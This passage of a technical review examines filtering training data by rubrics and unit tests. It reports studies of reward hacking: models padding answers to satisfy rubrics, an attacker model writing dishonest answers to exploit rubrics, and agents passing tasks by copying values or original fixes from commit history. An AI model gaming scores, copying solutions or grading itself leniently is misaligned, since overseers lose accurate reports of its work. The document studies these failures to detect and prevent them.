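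The weighting experiments tested weights on criteria, not on accepted examples. An earlier method called POW3R gives more weight to criteria that separate the current answers. In the comparison by Yazdani and colleagues, it met 74.3% of criteria, 0.9 percentage points more than ordinary GRPO. The advice on drawing candidates and weighting examples in rejection sampling is inferred from the formulas and isn't backed by training results.

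### Watching progress

An acceptance rate can rise from 20% to 30% for different reasons. The gate pass rate may have risen from 40% to 60% while half of the samples that passed the gate still reached the threshold, which suggests fewer serious errors. Or the gate pass rate may have stayed at 40% while the share of those samples that reached the threshold rose from 50% to 75%, which suggests better writing.

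The average soft score of attempts that pass the gates can fall even when no attempt has become worse. Suppose four of ten memos pass at first, with an average soft score of 0.8. After training, four more pass, and these average 0.5. The average for passing memos drops to 0.65 because weaker memos now pass. The average over all ten memos doesn't have this problem, so both are worth recording.

DRACO shows that an overall pass-rate curve can hide large differences between criteria. Most of the 21 criteria in its fixed rubric neared a 100% pass rate within 20 steps. The early rise in the overall rate came mainly from a few difficult criteria, especially one about protecting secret values, which began below 20%. Falling rejection rates can also be informative. In *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, the group gates rejected fewer groups on two of three tasks as training went on.

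Pass rates can be compared over time only if the tasks, rubric and judge stay the same. DRACO's pass rate averaged 74% with new criteria for each group, compared with about 95% for the agent trained on the fixed rubric, even though DRACO's agent was better. When Gandhi and colleagues graded DRACO's attempts with the fixed rubric, 91% of the verdicts were passes.

The judge can also drift if the model in training grades its own work. Gandhi and colleagues had successive versions of the agent repeat the grading that GPT-5.4 had done during training. In the first quarter of training, the agent passed 22% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed, and in the last quarter it passed 35%. A trainer who relied on the agent's own verdicts would have seen the pass rate rise partly because the agent had begun to grade more leniently.

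## Answers that score well on the rubric and are worse

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still give the higher score to the worse answer. Suppose a rubric for the reconciliation memo has twenty criteria, each met if the memo mentions a particular item. A three-page memo that mentions all twenty items but adds two false explanations scores 1, while a one-page memo that mentions fifteen and has no errors scores 0.75. A more careful judge would give the same scores, because no criterion covers false explanations.

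### Rubrics that reward content and rarely penalize errors

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, sorted 12,956 RubricHub criteria, written for 500 prompts, by what the judge has to check. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Rubrics are lopsided because a writer can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but not every way in which an answer might mislead, ramble or get a detail wrong.

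They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on medical rubrics, with a fairly accurate judge (GPT-OSS-120B). Three stronger models compared its answers with those of the original model. When they used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

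| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and for a given prompt, longer answers tended to meet more of the criteria that reward content but no more of those that check for errors.

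The rating method accounts for some of the decline. The judges had instructions to rank a short, accurate answer above a long list with several errors, which favours the original model. The scale for factual correctness is also based on the number of false claims, so a longer answer with the same share of errors gets a lower rating. As answers to a prompt met more of the content criteria, the number of false claims rose but their share did not. The trained model made more claims, probably with no higher error rate, so a patient reading its answer would see more false ones.

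On HealthBench questions, the same trained model lost only 0.24 points overall. This smaller loss more likely comes from the questions than from HealthBench's criteria, because the model had trained on RubricHub's rubrics in both cases and these ratings used no rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues relate it to the criteria, which are more balanced, with 76% of the weight on content.

### What a weighted sum pays for

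*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows the incentive directly. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the weighted rubric score changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9, no more than a harmless paraphrase did. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test changed it by 0.3.

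Reinforcement learning with this score taught a 4-billion-parameter model to earn the points that were easiest to get. Its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria, written by physicians, for whether an answer gets the main decision right for the person asking. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

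The damage depends on the kind of work. The same training improved creative and practical writing on a similar measure. In science, two judges compared answers without seeing a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained model in 262 of 300 comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna usually chose the untrained one. A long, thorough answer may suit someone studying a scientific question, but a parent with a sick baby first needs to know whether to go to hospital.

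### Rubrics for questions without an answer

A rubric can also require a claim that nobody can support. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces 169 tasks in which a question asks for a firm conclusion that the supplied documents don't justify. One asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials of prevention, so an honest answer has to say that they don't support any figure. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the reasoning that no trials means no chance of benefit. An answer of 0.0% scored 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

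To measure how often this happens, Qin and colleagues had eleven models write rubrics from the question and documents alone. Claude Opus then read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score well, whether or not it was honest. They counted a rubric as exploited if this answer scored at least as high as an honest reference answer and broke rules on a prepared list about what the documents support. Depending on the model that wrote them, rubrics were exploited on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks. Most of these were tasks with too little evidence. Rubrics by three Claude models were exploited on 52 to 60% of such tasks, but on none of the tasks whose question rested on a false premise.

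On 45 of the hardest tasks, rubrics written by eleven models failed at rates from 36% to 98%. A crude rubric that asked for a decisive, well-cited answer and penalized hedging failed on 64%, and seven of the eleven models did no better. Specific criteria may help the attacker, because they show which unsupported claim earns points. Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the failure rates for three models, from 36% to 22%, 42% to 36% and 67% to 49%.

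These percentages depend heavily on which model judges whether an answer broke the rules. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, the rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5 as the judge, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. The evidence that the problem exists is much stronger than the evidence for how often it occurs.

### Two judges during training

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on RubricHub's medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, graded the model's answers to HealthBench's hardest questions. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score had fallen 22 points from its peak by step 600.

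A judge that is too generous by a constant amount would shift its whole curve, but couldn't make the two curves move in opposite directions. The divergence therefore suggests that the model was learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly, though it could also arise if the stronger judge's errors changed as the answers changed.

Both judges used the same criteria, so this test mainly detects weaknesses of the training judge and can't reveal faults the criteria don't cover. Some criteria in the training rubrics reward form alone. For a question about a childhood elbow injury, one criterion requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and another requires two synonyms for the injury to appear at least twice each. Late in training, the model's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

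### Removing criteria at random

Yang and colleagues tried to make such shortcuts less reliable. At each training step, their method randomly removes some of a rubric's criteria and calculates the reward for every answer to a prompt from the same remaining criteria. A heading that satisfies "well organized" therefore earns points only some of the time.

With half the criteria removed, the average score from the stronger judge over steps 400 to 600 rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Removing 60% lowered the medical score to 27.7%, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered the task. Removing similar criteria together worked somewhat better in most comparisons, because a near-copy left in place can keep rewarding the same behaviour as the removed criterion.

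The medical gain is within the variation between runs. Two runs of a 4-billion-parameter model with the same settings averaged 23.1% and 26.2%. The science gain is larger, but random removal only slowed the decline. Without random removal, the model reached 67.5% in science before it deteriorated, so stopping near that peak would have produced a better model than continuing to train with either reward.

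Randomly removing criteria works by changing the target between updates, so it doesn't transfer directly to a single round of selection. A trainer who picks the best memo once, using half the criteria, just gets a noisier score. The trainer could instead select with some of the criteria and check whether the selected memos also do better on the rest. If they don't, the selection has probably favoured something specific to the criteria used.

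### Grouping criteria that belong together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changes how the criteria combine. A model sorts them into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where to send the patient. It rewrites each group as one paragraph and adds a failure clause, which describes a fault that fails the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. An answer receives a group's weight only if it meets all the group's criteria and avoids that fault.

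Grouping criteria changes how much an easy one adds to the score. Suppose a group has four equally weighted criteria that the model meets independently. In a weighted sum, meeting one of them always earns a quarter of the group's weight. In the grouped version, it earns the full weight if the answer also meets the other three, and nothing otherwise. If the model meets each of the other three half the time, meeting the fourth earns an eighth of the group's weight on average (0.5³). If it meets each of them 90% of the time, the average is 73% (0.9³). The grouped reward therefore favours completing a nearly complete group over meeting scattered criteria in several groups.

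The table shows the effect on the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Reward | HealthBench's detailed criteria | Physicians' criteria for the main decision |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, length limit halved | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria weighted three times as much | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Original criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
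| One overall rating from the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Weighted sum plus a criterion on fit | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Rewritten groups plus a criterion on fit | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Shorter answers and heavier weights barely helped. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points. The failure clauses had little measurable effect, since removing most of them lowered scores by 2.3 points, about as much as they varied between runs.

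The paper presents these results as evidence against the explanation by Mahmoud and colleagues, who blame the criteria that rubrics leave out. But its last two rows support both explanations. The added criterion is that the answer addresses the question, stays within its scope and suits the person asking. Adding it recovered 8.2 points under an ordinary weighted sum, almost as much as grouping did, and combining it with grouping recovered 17.1. Some of this gain is unsurprising, because the criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. Even the best version remained 11 points below the untrained model.

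Grouping criteria also makes them harder to judge. Mahmoud and colleagues examined criteria that a training judge had wrongly passed, and in 36% of these errors the answer met only some parts of a multi-part requirement. A trainer can instead have the judge grade each criterion separately and use a program to pass the group only if every criterion passes. One wrong failure then fails the whole group, and the risk grows with each added criterion, as it does with hard gates, so groups should be small.

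### Refining rubrics on the best answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that a rubric's accuracy matters most for the top answers. Reinforcement learning often limits how far the model moves from its starting point. At the optimum, such training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β sets the strength of the limit. When β is small, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring answers, so errors among the weak answers hardly matter. In their calculations, a reward that ranked only the top 10% of answers correctly came close to the best possible result after moderate training. With a reward that reversed the order of the top answers, performance looked acceptable at first and then collapsed.

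The same reasoning applies to choosing the best of n candidates. If no scores tie, the winner comes from the judge's top tenth of answers with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 34% for four candidates and 72% for twelve. With twelve candidates, most of the training set therefore comes from that top tenth, where a rubric can separate answers only if it distinguishes very good work from work that merely looks very good.

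Zhang and colleagues repeated a version of RubricHub's hardening step. In each round, GPT-4.1 compared the two strong-model answers that scored highest on the current rubric and added criteria to distinguish them. In one medical case, it added a requirement for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of two previously tied answers met. An 8-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on the refined rubrics won 34.4% of medical comparisons against a stronger reference model, up from 21.7% with the initial rubrics. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.300 to 0.351. In longer runs, quality still declined eventually, but later than with the initial rubrics.

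GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, so the HealthBench gain is better evidence than the comparisons. The refined rubrics were also inaccurate on pairs of strong answers, where they matched GPT-4.1's own preference only 48% of the time, up from 40%, with ties counted as errors.

This method doesn't necessarily correct the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found. The most common kind of change to the medical rubrics (16.7%) was to require explicit statements or justifications, while only 6.6% of changes added penalties or prohibitions. A trainer who refines rubrics this way should check that the new criteria don't just reward the longer of two good answers.

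### What carries over to rejection sampling

The experiments above use reinforcement learning, which updates the model hundreds of times against the same rubric. One round of best-of-n selection optimizes much less strongly for the rubric score, because it makes any answer at most n times as probable and the candidates come from a model that hasn't been trained against the rubric.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that supervised training on RubricHub's published answers, each the best of six by rubric score, raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on the physicians' criteria from 54.1 to 66.3. Reinforcement learning with the weighted sum had lowered it to 26.0. Selecting answers by rubric score evidently doesn't have to cause this collapse. But a stronger model wrote the published answers, so the gain may come from that model rather than the selection.

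Qin and colleagues tested selection without training. Claude Sonnet wrote five answers to each of 18 unanswerable tasks without access to the rubric, and they applied the trainer's rule of keeping the highest-scoring answer. The kept answer made an unsupported claim in 27.8% of tasks, compared with 44.4% for a random choice. In five tasks all the answers were dishonest, so no rubric could have helped. In the other 13, the highest-scoring answer was always honest. The same kind of rubric that fails against a determined attacker can therefore work well on ordinary candidates, at least in this small test.

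The pressure grows when the trainer repeats the process. Suppose 10% of a model's memos contain pages of irrelevant warnings, and the rubric always scores these padded memos above the others. If the trainer keeps the best of four and the new model reproduces the kept data exactly, the share of padded memos grows as follows:

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent single round | Padded memos |
|---|---|---|
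| 0 | – | 10% |
| 1 | best of 4 | 34% |
| 2 | best of 16 | 81% |
| 3 | best of 64 | 99.9% |

If training copied the selected data exactly, k rounds of best-of-n with an unchanged rubric would equal one round of best-of-nᵏ. Real training copies the data less exactly, so the change is slower, but a rubric that is safe for one round may not be safe for three.

Raising the score threshold can also make the memos in the training set worse while increasing their average rubric score. Suppose 10% of sampled memos are padded, and 80% of padded memos and 40% of the others score above 0.6. With a threshold of 0.6, padded memos make up 18% of those kept. If 40% of padded memos and 5% of the others score above 0.9, raising the threshold to 0.9 increases the padded share to 47%.

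Supervised training then teaches the model to imitate the whole memo, including the padding, and the new model would score higher on the same rubric.

Two of the tests above can catch this before training. The trainer can edit a few candidates, as in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, to check whether adding an extra item raises the score and removing the main conclusion lowers it. The trainer can also have a judge compare pairs of kept and rejected candidates without seeing the rubric. If the judge often prefers the rejected one, a person should read those pairs. Average length is also worth recording, though a length limit alone is unlikely to fix the rubric.

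### Gates that check substance and gates that check form

A hard gate can stop unsupported claims if the judge is told what the evidence supports. Qin and colleagues turned their prepared rules into rubrics that gave zero to any answer with an unsupported claim. On the 45 hard tasks, the attacker didn't exploit any of these rubrics. The result is partly built in, because the same rules were used both to score answers and to determine whether they were dishonest. The method also required someone to work out in advance what the documents support. Still, the result shows that a rubric for these tasks doesn't have to reward false claims.

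A gate doesn't help if a candidate can pass it by adding a sentence. Mahmoud and colleagues found that scores on criteria asking for safety disclaimers rose more than scores on any other kind, from 25.6% to 60.4% of the criteria's weight. Over the same period, safety ratings from judges who weren't using the rubric fell slightly. Used as a gate, "advises the user to consult a doctor" would have admitted more and more answers without making them safer. Compliance with prohibitions, such as not inventing facts, fell from 59.4% to 53.0%.

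The wording of a gate largely determines whether adding text helps a memo pass. A memo can pass "The memo has a section on the limits of the evidence" by including a heading and a standard paragraph. "Every stated cause appears in a source document" requires the judge to check the memo's claims one by one, so extra text gives the memo more chances to fail.

A gate that rejects unsupported claims will pass a memo that makes no claims, so it needs a second gate that requires an answer wherever the documents support one. The trainer should test both gates on some tasks with a clear answer and some without, because a gate that rejects confident answers when the answer is clear would teach the model to hedge.

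## Rubric filtering compared with unit-test filtering

Padding is much less of a problem for test suites than for rubrics, because adding text to a broken program doesn't make it pass its tests. But tests also give some wrong results, and they cover only part of what makes a code change good. Programming is the best field for comparing the two methods because the same task can have both a test suite and a rubric.

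### A filter made only of tests

*Marathoner* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses tests alone to select training data for long programming tasks. The tasks are based on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from 10,000 GitHub projects. In each task, the agent starts from the code before the pull request and has to add the same functionality. The instructions usually come from the first comment on the pull request. The tests that came with the pull request check the new functionality, and the project's older tests check that everything else still works. A trajectory enters the training set only if all the tests pass.

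The pool contained 50,000 such tasks and 3,000 longer ones, each made by joining five tasks. The teacher, Kimi K3, produced 14,159 passing trajectories in the Claude Code scaffold, 13,583 in Codex and 13,078 in OpenClaw. If it made one attempt at each task in each scaffold, about a quarter of its attempts passed. Joining tasks makes the filter much stricter, because one failed test in any of the five rejects the whole trajectory. A model that solves 70% of single tasks would solve only 17% of the joined ones if its failures were independent.

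Training a 9-billion-parameter model on these 40,820 trajectories, and then with reinforcement learning, raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 43.8% to 77.5%. The experiment did not include a model trained on unfiltered trajectories, so the filter's share of the gain is unknown.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the filter also removes faulty tasks, since a strong model has solved every task that remains. A passing trajectory shows that the tests accept at least one solution, but not that they accept other correct solutions or reject wrong ones.

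### Correct solutions that fail

In 2026, OpenAI audited the tasks in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, have tests that reject correct solutions. According to the technology news site The Decoder, some of the tests require a particular implementation and others check functions that the task doesn't mention.

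OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* (2026) reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then reviewed this benchmark too and found about 30% of its tasks flawed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* (2026) attributes the flaws to the tasks' origin in real software projects, which can make them too strict, too vague or misleading. Marathoner's tasks also come from real projects and pair a comment written for colleagues with tests written for one particular solution, so many of them probably have similar flaws.

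False rejects of this kind aren't random, because a narrow test can keep a patch (a set of line-by-line changes to the code) that the model remembers and discard a correct one that it worked out for itself. If a test calls a function by a name that the instructions never give, a candidate passes only if it uses that name, which the model can either guess or remember from the original fix. The Decoder names three models that could reproduce some of SWE-bench Verified's original fixes from memory: Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

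### Passes without the work

False accepts are harder to find because a wrong solution that passes looks like a right one in the results. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, passes that the agent hadn't earned. They traced the origin of each value in answers from runs of Agents' Last Exam, which grades most of its professional tasks with scripts. They counted a pass as unearned if the task required a calculation but the agent had copied the value or typed it in without calculating it. Unearned passes ranged from 1 of 22 for Claude Opus 5 to 10 of 21 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

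These verdicts show that the run contains no traceable calculation, not that the agent meant to cheat. Such a run is a bad training example even if the number is right, because the model learns to state a result without working it out.

The problem was less common on Terminal-Bench, where tests check the state of a computer after the agent has worked on it. Unearned results made up 4.5 to 12.1% of tasks there, depending on the model, compared with 10.3 to 50.5% on Agents' Last Exam. Many of Terminal-Bench's answers are programs, which leave fewer values to copy or invent. But the method can't detect a program written only to satisfy the tests, so these rates may be too low.

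Agents can also copy a whole solution. According to The Decoder, some models took their answers to SWE-Bench Pro tasks from the project's commit history. Marathoner's agents had internet access while they reproduced changes to GitHub projects, so an agent could in principle have passed every test by finding the original pull request online and copying it.

### What tests leave out

Even a correct test suite checks only how the program behaves. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built around the other things experienced engineers care about. Each of its 60 tasks has a deliberately vague request, such as "Make this faster", and a hidden rubric written by a senior engineer. Of the rubrics' 1,287 criteria, 374 are hard gates, and 203 of those (54%) have no functional-correctness label. Most of the 203 concern whether the agent checked its work, raised risks,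 explained its decisions or reported honestly what it had done.

In one task, a user of a charitable-giving app asked for a way to split donations between organizations. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and database structure, and all 267 of its tests passed, along with four tests in a browser. But the app could already split donations, and the agent had come across the existing code. A test filter would keep this trajectory, and training on it would teach the model to build a second version of an existing feature. In another task, the agent has to correct a typo in a configuration file. The correction is trivial, but deploying it could replace a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers, so the rubric requires the agent to warn the user.

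The 54% figure doesn't apply to programming in general. The engineers built every task around a point where a strong model had failed, so failures that ordinary tests miss are likely overrepresented.

The benchmark still uses tests. In 44 of the 60 tasks, the judge receives the results of automatic checks, usually the project's own tests, and treats them as evidence alongside the code and the trajectory. The judge can also see whether the agent changed the tests, which exposes some kinds of cheating. Heiner and colleagues block the agent's access to the web and to later versions of the code, and they add the rubric only after the agent has finished.

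Three models tested as judges each agreed with a software engineer on 85 to 86% of 293 verdicts on single criteria, and a second engineer agreed with the first on 85%. These figures may be somewhat high, because the engineers saw the models' verdict first whenever all three models agreed. The models differed more when asked which of two attempts was better. Gemini 4 Argon agreed with the first engineer on 14 of 15 pairs and GPT-6 Astra on only 9, though 15 pairs are too few for a firm comparison.

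### A rubric in place of tests

When a task has no tests, a model can write either tests or a rubric for it. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored each code repository and wrote a rubric for the repair. GPT-5 then graded each patch against the rubric without running any code.

The criteria fall into four groups:

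- the patch changes the right places and nothing else
- it does what the request asks
- it doesn't cheat, for example by weakening existing tests
- it should run without errors and behave as intended

Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met.

The criteria are more specific when the model explores the repository before writing them. For one task, a rubric written from the description alone required a change to "code paths handling relational operators in the parser". The rubric written after exploration required a particular method in a particular class. The second rubric is easier to grade against, but it could fail a correct patch with a different design, just as a narrow test could.

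The rubric scores agree fairly well with the benchmark's own tests, with a ROC-AUC of 0.886. This is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rubric score than a randomly chosen failing patch, counting a tie as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

Picking the best of many candidates is harder than comparing two. If the scores of passing and failing patches follow normal distributions with the same spread, then with a ROC-AUC of 0.886, the only passing patch among 16 would score highest about half the time.

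In the main experiment, two models each wrote 16 patches for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by the patch that each method selected:

| Selection method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Similarity to a patch by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5's overall rating, without a rubric | 37.1 | 50.2 |
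| Rubric | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect selection | 51.4 | 65.6 |

The rubric did best, closing 56 to 63% of the gap between random and perfect selection. Most of that improvement came from having a strong model read the patches, since GPT-5's overall rating already beat the model-written tests. The rubric scored 3.5 and 4.0 points higher than that rating on the two models' patches. Rubrics written without access to the repository scored 4.0 points lower on Qwen3-32B's patches, which cancels the advantage over the overall rating, and 1.4 points lower on the other model's.

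The experiment compares the rubric only with tests newly written by a model. The benchmark's own tests determine which patches count as correct, so they would score perfectly by definition. The experiment therefore can't show how a rubric compares with a good existing test suite.

Raghavendra and colleagues also examined patches from 100 tasks that passed the benchmark's tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 classified 54% of these rejections as substantive, most often because the patch missed the root cause of the problem or an edge case. The other 46% came from criteria that were redundant, required a particular fix or conflicted with the task. GPT-5 had also graded the patches, so it was partly reviewing its own grading, and engineers might classify the rejections differently.

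The original human-written patches provide further evidence of false rejects. They all pass the tests but averaged only 0.82 on these rubrics, losing the most points for where and how much they changed the code. A threshold of 0.9 would reject some patches that the projects adopted.

All these results concern selection at answer time, where the program picks one patch for the user and no model trains on it. Raghavendra and colleagues leave training to future work.

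### Cost and repeatability

In the same experiment, writing a rubric cost $0.245 per task and grading a patch cost $0.003. Writing tests cost $0.499 per task, and running them on a patch cost $0.001. For 16 candidates, the totals are $0.293 with a rubric and $0.515 with tests. Because each patch is cheaper to test than to grade, tests would become the cheaper option at about 130 candidates per task. If the project already has a usable test suite, tests are cheaper from the start, apart from the work of setting up an environment to run the code.

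Rubric verdicts vary a little between gradings. When GPT-5 graded 100 criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 five times each, its verdict changed on 2% of them. It changed on 9% of criteria written by the weaker Qwen3-32B. The Sonnet rubrics have about 20 criteria each, so a 2% rate means roughly one rubric in three contains an unstable criterion. An unstable criterion hardly affects a weighted score, but it can reverse the outcome if it is a hard gate.

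Grading programs are more consistent than rubric graders. When Sediqin and colleagues ran the grading scripts from Agents' Last Exam five times on the same saved output, all 108 tasks got the same verdict every time. The agents' work was much less repeatable. On Terminal-Bench, 68 of 180 passes came from tasks that the same agent failed at least once in five runs. In rejection sampling, a correct run is still a good example if the next run fails. But a low success rate makes each pass less trustworthy, because good candidates then make up a smaller share of those kept.

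### A scorer trained on test results

A third option is to train a model to predict whether a candidate would pass the tests. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) trained one on trajectories labelled by their test results. The model reads a whole trajectory and answers "yes" or "no", and the probability of "yes" is the score. The method needs tests to label the training data but not to score new candidates. Because there are no written criteria, a low score doesn't show what is wrong with the candidate. The model can also learn the tests' errors.

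Choosing the best of 32 trajectories with this scorer raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash's score on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0%, and Qwen3-Coder-Max's from 67.0% to 74.6%.

A scorer that does well at this kind of selection isn't necessarily a good training signal. Shum and colleagues compared two early versions that improved selection nearly equally, by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Reinforcement learning progressed steadily with the first but collapsed with the second. The first had a ROC-AUC of 0.764 and the second 0.669. The second's scores were also less accurate as probabilities, differing from the actual share of successes by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.08 for the first.

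Selecting the best of n candidates only requires the scorer to put a good candidate first for each task. Using one threshold for all tasks also requires a score of 0.8 to mean about the same thing on each task. The failed version often gave low scores to successful trajectories and high scores to unsuccessful ones, so no threshold would have separated them well. Raghavendra and colleagues' rubric results come from choosing among candidates for the same task, so they are weaker evidence for a filter that keeps every patch above a threshold.

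The final scorer worked best when combined with tests. In reinforcement learning, Shum and colleagues added its score, from 0 to 1, to a reward of 1 for solving the task. Solved attempts never received less than failed ones, and the scorer ranked the attempts within each group. Unfinished attempts also lost half a point. The combination reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. Training with the scorer alone progressed faster at first but ended with a weaker result than the combination.

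### Steps chosen by a rubric and runs chosen by tests

In *SWE-RM*, both signals apply to finished attempts. A rubric can also act earlier, while the agent is still working. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, researchers at ByteDance and ETH Zurich had an agent propose several possible actions at each step of a programming task. A judge scored each proposal from 0 to 4 on four equally weighted criteria:

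- whether it follows a sensible workflow, such as reproducing the fault before fixing it
- how much useful information it is likely to produce
- whether it builds on what the agent has already learned
- whether it avoids mistakes and repetition

The agent carried out only the action that scored highest on the rubric, then proposed new ones. The finished trajectory entered the training set if the tests passed.

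The researchers trained a 36-billion-parameter model on 500 trajectories collected in each way:

| Training data | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 28.0% |
| Tests only | 36.6% |
| Tests, with the rubric choosing from 3 actions | 39.3% |
| Tests, with the rubric choosing from 5 actions | 42.6% |

A variant that compared stretches of five or seven steps instead of single actions scored 40.2 to 40.5%. With five actions to choose from, the trained models' average run also fell from 35.2 steps to 32.0, and their share of runs with an avoidable error, such as opening a file that doesn't exist, fell from 32.7% to 27.8%. Tests alone don't discourage such errors, because an agent can correct them and still pass.

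The judge had the reference patch, the known correct fix for the task, so it could score a trajectory higher for opening the right file before anything in the trajectory pointed there. The six-point gain over tests alone therefore doesn't show how well a rubric works without a reference. A judge scoring an agent's work on a reconciliation memo would have a reference only if someone had already solved the task.

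The smaller differences are also uncertain. In separate experiments on the same benchmark, Slinko and colleagues found that two evaluations of one trained model could differ by up to 4.8 points, well above the 2.7-point gain from choosing between three actions.

A second test used a stronger starting model, which solved 48.0% of the tasks. After training on trajectories filtered by tests alone, it solved 46.8%, and with the rubric added and three actions at each step, it solved 50.6%. These differences are again small enough to be noise. The judge solved only 43% of the benchmark, so if the gain is real, a judge can be useful without being the better programmer, at least when it has the answer.

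### How strict the filter has to be

Both tests and rubrics cost money to write and apply, so it matters how much a strict filter improves the trained model. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, replaced tests with a much cheaper comparison. A teacher model first receives a random function from a repository and a vague instruction that there is some kind of bug near it. It makes a change, and then writes a description of that change in the form of a pull request. In a second run, the same model sees only the description and tries to make the change again. The check measures how much of the first patch, P₁, appears in the second, P₂:

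r = (number of changed lines in both P₁ and P₂) / (number of changed lines in P₁).

r is the fraction of the first run's changed lines that the second run reproduces. If the first run changes ten lines and the second reproduces six of them, r is 0.6, however many other lines the second run changes. The method doesn't require tests, so it works on any repository. But r doesn't measure correctness. It is high when both runs contain the same mistake, and low when the second run's patch is correct but written differently from the first's.

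Shen and colleagues trained models on trajectories from the second run, with a minimum r of 0 (no filtering), 0.25, 0.75 or 1. With up to 7,400 training examples, the models performed similarly at every threshold. Training on trajectories from the first run, which have no reference to match, also gave comparable results.

Shen and colleagues found no significant difference between the thresholds (p = .066) and take this as confirmation that unverified data works as well as verified data. That conclusion is too strong, because a test with only a few runs per setting can easily miss a difference of two or three points. The fact that a stricter threshold brought no visible benefit is better evidence.

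A different filter did improve results when Shen and colleagues trained a model for a single repository. They discarded first-run trajectories with very large patches or very long tool outputs. Excessive editing may therefore harm training data more than failure to reproduce an arbitrary change does.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Slinko and colleagues, where training only on trajectories that passed real tests was about three points better than training on failures. Those failures had definitely not solved the task, while a trajectory with low overlap may contain a good change. Both studies used trajectories from a stronger teacher, so neither shows that a model can safely train on its own unfiltered attempts. *SERA* also didn't compare its filter with a rubric, or include anything like GraphForge's random picks from the same tasks.

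Slinko and colleagues also tried keeping the failed trajectories but leaving out their worst steps. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled each step as good, unnecessary or harmful. During training, the harmful steps stayed in the text that the model read, but the model didn't learn to reproduce them. It could therefore still learn from the later steps that corrected a mistake. All the training sets came from the same pool:

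| Training data | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| 5,000 passing trajectories | 30.9% |
| The same, plus 5,000 failing trajectories | 28.5% |
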